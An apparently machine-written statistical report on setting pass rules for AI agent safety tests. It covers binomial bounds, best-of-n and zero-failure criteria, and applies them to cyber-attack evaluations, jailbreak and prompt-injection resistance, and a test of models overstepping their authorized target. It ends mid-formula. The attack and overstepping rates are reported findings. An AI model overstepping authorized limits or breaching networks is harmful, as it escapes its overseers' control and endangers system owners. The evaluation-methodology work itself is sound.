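# Statistically Sound Pass Criteria for Agent Reliability in Safety Evaluations

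## Per-attempt success rates and what a pass rule can show

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Companies and government institutes test agents before and after release, and many of these tests concern safety. Testers let the agent attempt a task several times, grade each attempt as a success or a failure, and apply a pass rule to turn the results into a verdict. For example, an agent might have to succeed in ten out of ten attempts to pass, or might be judged to lack a dangerous ability if it fails sixteen out of sixteen. An attempt at a realistic task can take hours and cost hundreds of dollars, so the verdict is often based on only about ten attempts, and chance can greatly affect the results. Factory inspectors had the same problem with batches of manufactured goods. Their solution, acceptance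 sampling, became common during World War II, and much of its vocabulary also applies to testing agents.

### Why one attempt succeeds and the next fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much it favors the most probable tokens. In an agent, random differences compound because the model's output and its tools' results become input to the next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in a total of twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted the 500 software repairs in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Two attempts at the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. Depending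 on the configuration, the best of the ten runs completed 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the repairs than the worst.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model always choose the most probable token, did not remove the variation. One model, Qwen3-32B, still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The hardware running a model rounds and groups calculations slightly differently from one moment to the next, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

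Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than an average over 500 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in commercial web software, reports a model whose scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across three runs, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each run. On an expense-claim task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 on all three. *SaaS-Bench* interprets Doubao's steady score as a hint of deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because an agent that does well on half its attempts still has a one-in-eight chance of doing badly on all three.

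The model's environment also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, slow responses and time-outs among the sources.

Since the outcome of an attempt is partly random, the quantity to measure is a probability. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single fresh attempt succeeds under the stated test conditions. Its value depends on the whole set-up, including the model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model, DeepSWE-preview, completed 31.4% of the repairs at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with nothing else changed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, the measured rate depends on the testers' procedure and scoring rule as well as on the model.

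If each of n attempts succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, then the number of successes, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts succeed. An agent with p = 0.5 is most likely to succeed five times in ten attempts, but it does so in only 25% of ten-attempt tests. It succeeds seven or more times in 17% of them, and three or fewer times in another 17%. The formula applies to repeated attempts at one task. Tests that mix easy and hard tasks, or whose attempts share a memory or a faulty server, need a different model.

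### Two kinds of claim

A reliability claim is a claim that p is at least some level, where success means that the agent behaved as required. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If success means staying within the target, the natural claim about GPT-6 Astra is that p is at least, say, 0.95 or 0.99.

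A rule-out claim puts an upper limit on p, where success means that the agent accomplished a dangerous task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and directs agents to break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Someone could base a rule-out claim on GPT-5.6 Sol's record, for instance that it breaks into this network in at most 10% of attempts, given the same tools and budget.

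The arithmetic of the two claims is the same, since a tester can always count failures in place of successes. The wording of a rule-out claim needs some care, though. A flat statement that an agent "cannot" do something falls with the first success, and no finite number of failures can prove it. "At most 10%" is a claim that a test can support. (Some testers instead count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, which measures something other than p.)

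### Two errors and one curve

Because results vary by chance, any pass rule will sometimes give the wrong verdict. To say how often, the tester of a reliability claim first has to choose two success rates. An agent at the unacceptable rate must nearly always fail the test, and an agent at the acceptable rate, which is higher, should nearly always pass. The false-pass risk is the probability that an agent at the unacceptable rate passes, and the false-fail risk is the probability that an agent at the acceptable rate fails. Quality control has older names for these risks. McGraw Hill's *Glossary* of operations management calls them the consumer's risk, because the buyer ends up with a bad batch, and the producer's risk, because the maker loses a good one. For a rule-out claim, the unacceptable rate is higher than the acceptable rate.

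In the notation of *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector's plan consists of n, the number of items to sample, and c, the largest number of defective items in the sample for which the batch is still accepted. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of acceptance against the true quality of the batch. As *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains, inspectors usually put the percentage of defective items on the horizontal axis, so the curve falls from left to right. It rises if the horizontal axis shows an agent's success rate instead.

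If an agent must succeed in at least nine of ten attempts to pass, its probability of passing is p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p), where p is its success rate per attempt. This probability is 1% at p = 0.5, 15% at p = 0.7, 38% at p = 0.8, 74% at p = 0.9 and 91% at p = 0.95. It rises gradually with p, whereas an ideal rule would fail every agent below the required rate and pass every agent above it.

A pass rule needs many attempts to distinguish reliably between similar success rates. Suppose that 0.80 is the unacceptable rate and 0.95 the acceptable one. The nine-of-ten rule then has a false-fail risk of 9%, which many developers could accept, and a false-pass risk of 38%, which makes it nearly useless as a safeguard. Requiring ten out of ten cuts the false-pass risk to 11% but raises the false-fail risk to 40%. No threshold on ten attempts keeps both risks low. Allowing up to five failures in fifty attempts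 lowers the false-pass risk to 4.8% and the false-fail risk to 3.8%.

The number of attempts a test needs depends heavily on the distance between the two rates. Telling 0.94 from 0.95 with both risks at 5% takes about 5,600 attempts. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* warns that testers who ignore this gap, which statisticians call delta, get a flawed picture of their risk. The warning applies to agent tests too, because a rule with a single threshold and no second rate leaves one of the two errors unexamined.

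### Exact bounds, and what "95% confidence" means

The curve runs from a known p to the chance of a result. After a test the tester has the result and wants to know p. The exact method for this is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which keeps every value of p under which the observed count would not have been too surprising. For x successes in n attempts, the two ends of the 95% interval are the values that satisfy

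P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 when p is at the lower bound, and

P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 when p is at the upper bound.

When no attempt succeeds, the lower bound is 0, and when all succeed, the upper bound is 1. "Exact" means that the calculation uses the binomial formula. The common bell-curve approximation is unreliable in small samples. After ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, even though ten attempts can't prove that the agent never fails.

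The 95% describes the method. If testers ran many such tests and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p of the agent under test. The share can exceed 95% because successes come in whole numbers and the method errs toward wider intervals. Saying that this agent's p has a 95% probability of lying in this interval would also require an assumption about which values of p were plausible before the test. The 95% accounts only for chance variation in the results. If the grader marks failures as successes, or if the test differs from real use, the interval can be narrow but wrong.

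Only the lower side of the interval matters for a pass rule, so the tester can put the whole 5% error probability there. Nine successes in ten attempts then give a one-sided lower bound of 61%, far below the observed 90%. Passing the nine-of-ten rule therefore shows only that the agent's success rate is at least 61%, at 95% confidence. On the operating characteristic curve, an agent at p = 0.61 correspondingly has a 5% chance of passing.

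A pass counts against a given value of p only if an agent with that value would rarely have passed. Kaur works this out for clean records, in which a model produces no harmful output. A model that causes harm in 1% of trials has just under a 5% chance of causing none in 299 independent trials, and 299 is the smallest number of clean trials that rules out a 1% harm rate at the 5% level. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all of them is strong evidence against a 1% rate, because a model with that rate would achieve it only about once in 200 tests. The same result is almost no evidence against a 0.1% rate, because a model with that rate would achieve it 59% of the time.

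The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 0%. If it came from ten attempts, the model could still overstep its target in up to 26% of cases. With a hundred attempts, the bound would be 3%. Calculating a bound requires the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

"The Last Ones" is an AISI simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

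The observed success rate doubled. AISI published these counts without intervals, but the exact 95% intervals calculated from them are about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and about 26% to 88% for the second. These intervals overlap widely, but the overlap alone does not settle whether the underlying rates differ, since two results can differ convincingly even when their intervals overlap.

Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine successes in twenty attempts as fixed and assumes that the checkpoints are equally good, so chance alone decides which attempts succeed. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time (a p-value of 0.37, unrelated to the p used elsewhere in this report). Researchers conventionally want less than 5%, which would have required 9 of 10 from the second checkpoint after 3 of 10 from the first. Similarly, a single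 agent that succeeded on 45% of its attempts would succeed three times or fewer in 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in 26%.

This does not show that the checkpoints are equal. AISI judged the newer one stronger and had other evidence, including 3 completions in 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint had not finished. That judgement may well be right, but the increase from three to six on the first simulation adds little support for it.

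The same small samples provide much stronger evidence against a rule-out claim. If the first checkpoint's true success rate were 5%, three or more successes in ten attempts would occur in about one in 90 tests. Ten attempts were therefore enough to reject any claim that the model finishes this attack in at most 5% of attempts. That is precise enough to support AISI's conclusion that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own.

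A larger comparison would have taken many more tokens, since AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. On its narrower cyber tasks, AISI gives models five attempts each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Performance on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the 3 of 10 result depends on that limit. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%, a tester needs roughly 50 attempts per checkpoint, or up to 10 billion tokens for the two checkpoints at that limit.

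EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the median run on Zero Energy, the harder network, cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which would cost about $2,000 at the median price, and this puts the one-sided lower bound on its success rate at 78%. Raising that bound to 99% would take 299 runs without a failure and cost about $50,000.

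## Best-of-n rules: at least one success in n attempts

A best-of-n rule counts a task as passed if at least one of n attempts succeeds. Developers use such rules mostly when they test for dangerous abilities, so a "pass" usually means that the agent managed to do something harmful. If the attempts are independent, an agent with per-attempt success rate p fails all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its probability of passing is therefore

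P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With sixteen attempts, the probability of passing is 15% at p = 0.01, 56% at p = 0.05, 81% at p = 0.1 and 97% at p = 0.2. The operating characteristic curve is nearly flat above p = 0.2, so a pass does almost nothing to separate an agent that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. A fail is more informative, because it is 30 times as likely from an agent at p = 0.01 as from one at p = 0.2.

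The exact bounds, at one-sided 95% confidence, look like this for several values of n:

| Attempts (n) | A pass shows that p is above | A fail shows that p is below | Agent passes half the time at p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 45% | 13% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 2.3% |

As n increases, a fail becomes stronger evidence of a low success rate, but a pass becomes weaker evidence of reliability. A tester who raises n from 1 to 30 to get better evidence of reliability makes the test easier, so a pass shows less than success on a single attempt would have.

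### pass@k and its estimator

The matching metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It became standard in code generation after 2021, when OpenAI researchers used it to score Codex, an early program-writing model. It suits code generation because a user can generate many programs, run tests on them, and keep one that passes. Where nobody can check the answers, the user doesn't know which attempt to keep. For this reason, *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which scores models on bookkeeping for crypto-assets, describes its best-of-three score as a capability ceiling "rather than a reliability figure".

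Making exactly k attempts at a task gives only a yes or a no. The Codex researchers instead made n attempts, with n larger than k, counted the successes, c, and calculated

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all sets of k recorded attempts in which every attempt failed. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, because any k of the n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and averaging over every such set doesn't change the expected value. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is too low on average. With two attempts and p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75, but the simpler formula averages 0.625.

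An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran sixteen attempts at each of a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a program to recover a hidden string, and recorded pass@12. Under the formula, a challenge scores 0 with no successes, 0.75 with one and 0.95 with two. OpenAI adds that it took the metric "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts) but does not define "best set". If it means the twelve most favourable attempts, a single success gives a score of 1 and the rule is really best-of-16.

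At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the average success rate. OpenAI used pass@1 over three rollouts for CVE-Bench, a set of vulnerable web applications that the agent must break into, and presented it as a measure of consistency. OpenAI reasoned that a consistent attacker spends less and can evade defences triggered by large numbers of attempts. Pass@1 measures consistency better than pass@12 because every failure lowers it. But it is still an average over tasks, so a score of 50% could come from an agent that always solves the same half of the challenges or from one that solves every challenge half the time.

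Two agents can have the same pass@1 and pass the same number of tasks at least once, yet differ in how many they pass every time. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of 56 physics research tasks, reports results from three trials per task. GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" setting and GPT-6.1 Sol both had a pass@1 of 19.6% and passed 17 tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra passed 4 tasks in all three trials and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 6. At its "max" setting, GPT-6 Astra also passed 17 tasks at least once, but passed 9 in all three trials.

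### Sixteen trials on OpenAI's cyber range

OpenAI's cyber range has fifteen attack scenarios on emulated networks. A model gets sixteen trials at each scenario and passes the scenario if at least one trial succeeds. The headline score is the percentage of scenarios passed. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of 15 (73%), and the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 (80%).

By the bounds above, each "PASS" establishes at 95% confidence only that the model's success rate on that scenario exceeds about 0.3%. The label covers anything from one to sixteen successes in sixteen attempts, though sixteen successes would have put the lower bound at 83%. Each "FAIL" establishes only that the rate is below about 17%, so the model could still break in on one attempt in six or seven.

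OpenAI had a reason to prefer a generous rule, since best-of-16 detects weak abilities that a stricter rule would miss. It uses the range as one of three warning signs for what it calls High cyber capability, and it applied the matching safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking because it could not rule that capability out. Even best-of-16 misses some weak abilities, because a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts fails all sixteen 44% of the time.

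The rule is much less suitable for comparing models. OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 Thinking "a step down" from GPT-5.3-Codex on the range, but the two models' verdicts differ on just one scenario, Firewall Evasion. If both models succeeded on 4.2% of attempts in that scenario, they would receive different verdicts half the time.

A stranger case is Leaked Token, in which the agent exploits insecure services and then uses stolen credentials to move through the network. GPT-5.2-Codex passed it, but GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed. If all three had the same success rate p per attempt, and therefore the same probability q of passing, this exact sequence would have probability q(1 − q)², which is at most 15%, reached when p is about 2.5%. At that rate, exactly one of the three would pass 44% of the time, and each model would be equally likely to be the one that passed.

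Leaked Token also stands out because its result is unusual among the fifteen scenarios in the table. Two models with the same success rate, anywhere between about 1% and 11%, have a 13% to 25% chance of a reversal, in which the older model passes and the newer one fails. If four of the fifteen scenarios had success rates in that range, 42% to 68% of comparisons would show at least one reversal.

Chance could easily have produced the pattern, but whether it probably did depends on how many of its sixteen trials GPT-5.2-Codex won, which the card omits. The two later models failed all 32 of their trials. If those trials are pooled, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.33 if GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded once, 0.11 if it succeeded twice and 0.03 if it succeeded three times. Because the reader picked this row out of fifteen, it would take about five successes to show convincingly that the ability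 had declined. Printing the count in place of "PASS" would have answered the question without any more trials.

In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept the sixteen-trial rule. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, including three that GPT-5.4 Thinking had failed (Leaked Token, Firewall Evasion and one other), which OpenAI attributes to the new model's persistence. If the two models were equally good, each changed verdict would be equally likely to favour either one, so the chance of all three favouring GPT-5.5 would be one in eight. The rise from 73% to 93% is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, although other results in the same card also favour GPT-5.5.

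Some of those results come from AISI, which reported both pass@1 and pass@5 on its expert-level cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on pass@1 and 71.4% on pass@5, and GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% and 90.5%. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded on 52.4% of attempts at every task, its pass@5 would have been about 98%. The actual 71.4% means that it solved some tasks dependably and others almost never, so retrying helped less than its average success rate suggests.

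A best-of-n verdict can also hide disagreement over the number of successes, because any count above zero passes. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, whereas Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's count as 2 of 10.

### Newer cards and other developers

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The six automated cyber benchmarks it adopted in the new card do not include the cyber range, but it still uses best-of-n scoring. On ExploitBench, the agent tries to turn 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code. Otherwise, OpenAI adds up the distinct intermediate steps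 reached across all five attempts, so two attempts that each got halfway by different routes can earn more together than either would alone.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, passing on all 41 flaws. A pass on one flaw shows only that p, the chance of success on a single attempt, exceeds 1%. But if p were the same for every flaw, it would have to be at least 41% for the model to have even a 5% chance of passing on all 41. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because the model may have seen these old flaws in training.

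For SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 and counts the tokens used over all four attempts. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2% at pass@4 with about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 68.7%. Including failed attempts in the token count makes a best-of-n score much easier to interpret.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, also gives two figures in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 long attack scenarios, and its average success rate was 59%. The gap is wider for weaker models. According to its system card, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of 11 such scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 11%.

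Outside OpenAI the rules vary, and so does the reporting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for published safety results at or near zero from eight developers and selected one claim from each where he could. Three of the claims, all from 2025, came with a count:

- OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at a single task for o3-mini, which puts p below 26% on that task.
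- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges at Pass@30. With thirty attempts per challenge, p is below 9.5% on each.
- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges, where one success was enough and the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. The bound is 45% for a challenge with five attempts and 9.5% for one with thirty.

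The 13 in "0 of 13" is the number of challenges, and the bound on each challenge depends on the number of attempts, so this may not be the strongest of these results, even though it looks like it. Singh points out that counts of tasks and counts of attempts can't be treated as the same thing.

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects, which doesn't establish that there were no defects without a count or a rounding rule. Singh found no qualifying document for Mistral. He chose the earliest suitable document in each case, so the audit does not measure how common these practices are. A developer that omitted a denominator in one claim may well have given it elsewhere.

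### Attackers who can try again

For some threats, the right question is whether any attempt succeeds. A criminal who scans thousands of companies for a way in needs only one success, knows at once when an attempt has worked, and often loses only money when one fails. Defenders must therefore stop every attempt. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI scores resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) against an attacker who is allowed n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. On a separate test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At those average rates, an attacker with a hundred independent tries would have had a 98% chance of getting through at least once before the improvement and a 19% chance after it.

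In a test, n normally reflects the tester's budget, which may be very different from the attacker's. An agent with p = 0.001 fails a sixteen-attempt test more than 98% of the time, but an attacker who makes a thousand attempts with it has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring an attacker's expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if the average attempt costs m dollars, the metric estimates m/p. In one of Irregular's own cyber challenges, a state-of-the-art model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a recently published flaw, the same model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per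 success. Many criminals could afford either sum, and Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved despite the low success rates.

An attacker who spends exactly $224, the average cost per success on the first challenge, has about a 64% chance of succeeding and would need to spend about $670 for a 95% chance. These estimates rest on few successes. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would give about the reported 4.16%. In that case, the exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between roughly $190 and $38,000.

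The test's step limit also affects the price per success. Successful runs on the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs can continue for up to 1,000 steps. An attacker who abandoned any run that reached $10 would pay at most about $240 per success if all the successful runs finished within that amount.

When no run succeeds, the metric is undefined, and Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up. The exact bound puts p below roughly 3/n after n failures, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. Spending $10,000 without a success implies a lower bound of about $3,300, and spending $2 implies one of about 67 cents. Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign that the task is likely beyond the model's ability. That is hard to justify from the count alone,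 because an agent with p = 0.01 fails a hundred attempts in a row 37% of the time.

Irregular lists other limits of cost per success as a measure. Skilled attackers may have better tools and pay less than the testers did, while unskilled ones may be unable to reproduce the testers' set-up. Live defences can raise an attacker's cost. Because prices fall, a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts as well. Better models also lower the cost. According to the GPT-5.5 card, Irregular found that the cost per success on its long scenarios was 2.7 times lower with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4.

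Cost matters less when a failed attempt does damage to the attacker. Irregular's example is a state-backed group going after one particular live system, where a failure can alert the defenders, close the route or cause a political crisis. Suppose that each failed attempt has probability d of ending the operation. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

An agent with p = 0.05 eventually succeeds 100% of the time if failures are harmless, 34% if one failure in ten ends the operation, and under 10% if half of them do. When half of failures end the operation, an agent with p = 0.6 succeeds 75% of the time. Both agents would probably pass a best-of-16 test, the weaker one 56% of the time and the stronger one almost always, but they pose very different threats to a closely monitored target.

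## Unbroken runs of successes

"Ten successes in a row" can describe two different rules. In a zero-failure test, the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance, and the agent passes only if every one succeeds. Under a streak rule, the agent passes as soon as it has k successes in a row, wherever they fall in a longer series of attempts. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds ten times fails a ten-attempt zero-failure test but meets a streak rule with k = 10. Adding attempts can only make a zero-failure test harder to pass and a streak rule easier to meet.

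### Zero-failure tests

An agent with success rate p passes a zero-failure test of n attempts with probability pⁿ. At the unacceptable rate, this probability must not exceed the false-pass risk. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(false-pass risk) / ln(unacceptable rate)

rounded up to a whole number. For an unacceptable rate of 95% and a false-pass risk of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 attempts. No other test with a fixed number of attempts reaches the same false-pass risk with fewer. The table keeps the risk at 5%, which means 95% confidence after a pass.

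| Unacceptable rate | Attempts, all successful | Agent passes half the time at p = | Agent passes 95% of the time at p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 97.6% | 99.82% |
| 95% | 59 | 98.8% | 99.91% |
| 99% | 299 | 99.77% | 99.983% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 99.977% | 99.9983% |

Certifying a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. For a 95% success rate, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of attempts from 59 to 90.

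A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. For a small failure rate q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean attempts is about 3/n. Medical statisticians use the rule for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular reaction, the reaction probably affects fewer than one patient in 500. The shortcut is cautious because it overstates the bound. It gives 10% for thirty attempts, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% for ten attempts, where the exact bound is 26%.

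Zero-failure tests reject many good agents. An agent with p = 99% fails only a fifth as many attempts as one at the unacceptable rate of 95%, yet it passes the 59-attempt test only 55% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail only about once in 1,150 attempts. In every row of the table, an agent needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the unacceptable one to pass that often. A longer zero-failure test rejects even more good agents. Only a plan that allows some failures can lower both the risk of rejecting a good agent and the risk of passing a bad one.

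*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) defends the strict rule of allowing no failures. It proposes the rule for software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills, using 60, 600 or 1,500 images of minors for reliabilities of 95%, 99.5% and 99.8% respectively. The paper objects that when some failures are allowed, nobody can tell whether the allowance reflects an acceptable error rate or excuses blurred photographs and other flaws in the test set. If none are allowed, testers have to fix those flaws before they run the test.

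Under the strict rule, a single odd result can also have a large effect. In a simulation by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, the software had to treat everyone who looked younger than 26.9 as a possible minor to catch all 600 minors in one sample, but a cut-off of 25.1 was enough for a different sample of 1,500. One outlier in the smaller sample caused the difference. They chose each cut-off after seeing the results, so the software was certain to pass, and they acknowledge that this can make it look more reliable than it is. A developer who adjusts an agent's prompt until it succeeds on a fixed set of attempts creates the same problem, so the formula holds only for new attempts made after the last adjustment.

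### Clean records in red-team suites

When a model produces no harmful output on a red-team suite, the result is a passed zero-failure test in which each prompt is an attempt. Kaur calls this a false certification if the model does cause harm at some assumed rate, and calculates its probability for eight suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Because the harm rates are assumed, the results reflect the size of each suite and don't measure any model's safety.

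At a harm rate of 1%, the chance of false certification is below 5% on seven of the eight suites, but at 0.1% it is below 5% on none of them. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 73% chance of a clean record on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and a 12% chance on the largest suite. At 0.01%, its chance of a clean record on the largest suite would be 81%. Two of the suites measure something other than harmful output. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would be little evidence about harm, however many prompts the suite had.

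Kaur's analysis also shows how much information the zero-failure rule can discard. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, and sees one harmful output in 520 prompts. That result is about seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, because a model at 1% would produce about five harmful outputs on average. A zero-failure rule would fail the model even though the evidence favors the lower rate.

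The n attempts must also be independent. A red-teamer who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the model's last reply, has made one attempt, which Kaur calls a campaign. A second attempt would start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting prompts instead of campaigns would inflate n a hundredfold.

But a skilled campaign can provide far more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. If a campaign draws harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time, such a model passes two independent campaigns only 1% of the time, so two clean campaigns are enough for 95% confidence. Kaur uses the 90% figure as an illustration. To measure the actual rate, a developer would have to run the procedure on a model that certainly has the harmful ability. Developers routinely build such reference models, but according to Kaur they almost never report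 the result. They would also need to know how often the procedure succeeds against acceptable models. If it did so 85% of the time, only about 2% of acceptable models would pass two campaigns, and the test would reject nearly all of them.

### A 100-episode robot exam

In Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a coding agent writes programs that control a simulated two-armed robot.

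The agent revises each program on practice layouts of the table and objects. The computer draws 100 new layouts for an exam only after the program is final. The program gets one attempt, and to pass it must complete the task on at least 95 of them without a single safety abort, such as dropping an object off the table or pushing one out of the workspace.

The requirement of 95 successes allows failures, but the abort rule is a zero-failure test with n = 100. When Claude Code wrote the programs, 12 of 20 reached 95 successes, but five of those 12 failed because of one to four aborts. Bai and colleagues calculate that a program with a true abort rate of 1% passes the abort rule 37% of the time, and one with a 3% rate passes 5% of the time. An exam with no aborts is therefore consistent with an abort rate of up to 3.0% at one-sided 95% confidence, or 3.6% by the two-sided interval they report.

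To find out whether bad luck explained the failures, they ran four of the five failed programs on 300 further layouts. All four completed the task 96% to 97% of the time, but their abort rates differed:

| Task | Aborts in exam (100 layouts) | Aborts in re-run (300 layouts) | 95% interval from re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a phone on a stand | 1 | 0 | 0–1.2% |
| Hanging a mug | 1 | 3 | 0.2–2.9% |
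| Stacking two bowls, third program | 4 | 8 | 1.2–5.2% |
| Stacking two bowls, second program | 2 | 11 | 1.8–6.5% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the exam gave the correct result for both bowl-stacking programs, and that the phone program probably failed by bad luck. The mug program is borderline. At an abort rate of 1%, it would fail about two exams in three, and a pass would be no more informative than its failure was.

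The re-run included only programs that had failed, so it could reveal wrongful failures but not wrongful passes. When Bai and colleagues later reused three of the seven passing programs on new layouts, one aborted. Requiring no aborts across 299 layouts would have certified an abort rate below 1%. This was feasible, since each of the 20 campaigns already ran between 262 and 1,177 simulated episodes, but it would have failed a quarter of programs with an abort rate of only 0.1%.

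### Streaks anywhere in a series

Under a streak rule, a failure costs the agent only its current count, which goes back to zero. The series therefore consists of repeated tries at the streak, each of which succeeds with probability pᵏ. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) includes a proof that exactly j failures precede the first complete streak with probability pᵏ(1 − pᵏ)ʲ. The average number of failures is then (1 − pᵏ)/pᵏ. Since a share 1 − p of attempts fail on average, dividing by 1 − p gives the average number of attempts:

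expected attempts = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

If passing requires 10 successes in a row (k = 10), an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 42 attempts on average, including about eight failures. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time needs about 2,046. Without a cap on attempts, every agent whose success rate p is above zero eventually passes, so a pass shows only that p is above zero unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

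With a cap, the probability of passing follows from a recursion. Let F(m) be the probability that the agent completes the streak within m attempts. F(m) is 0 when m is less than k, F(k) is pᵏ, and for larger m

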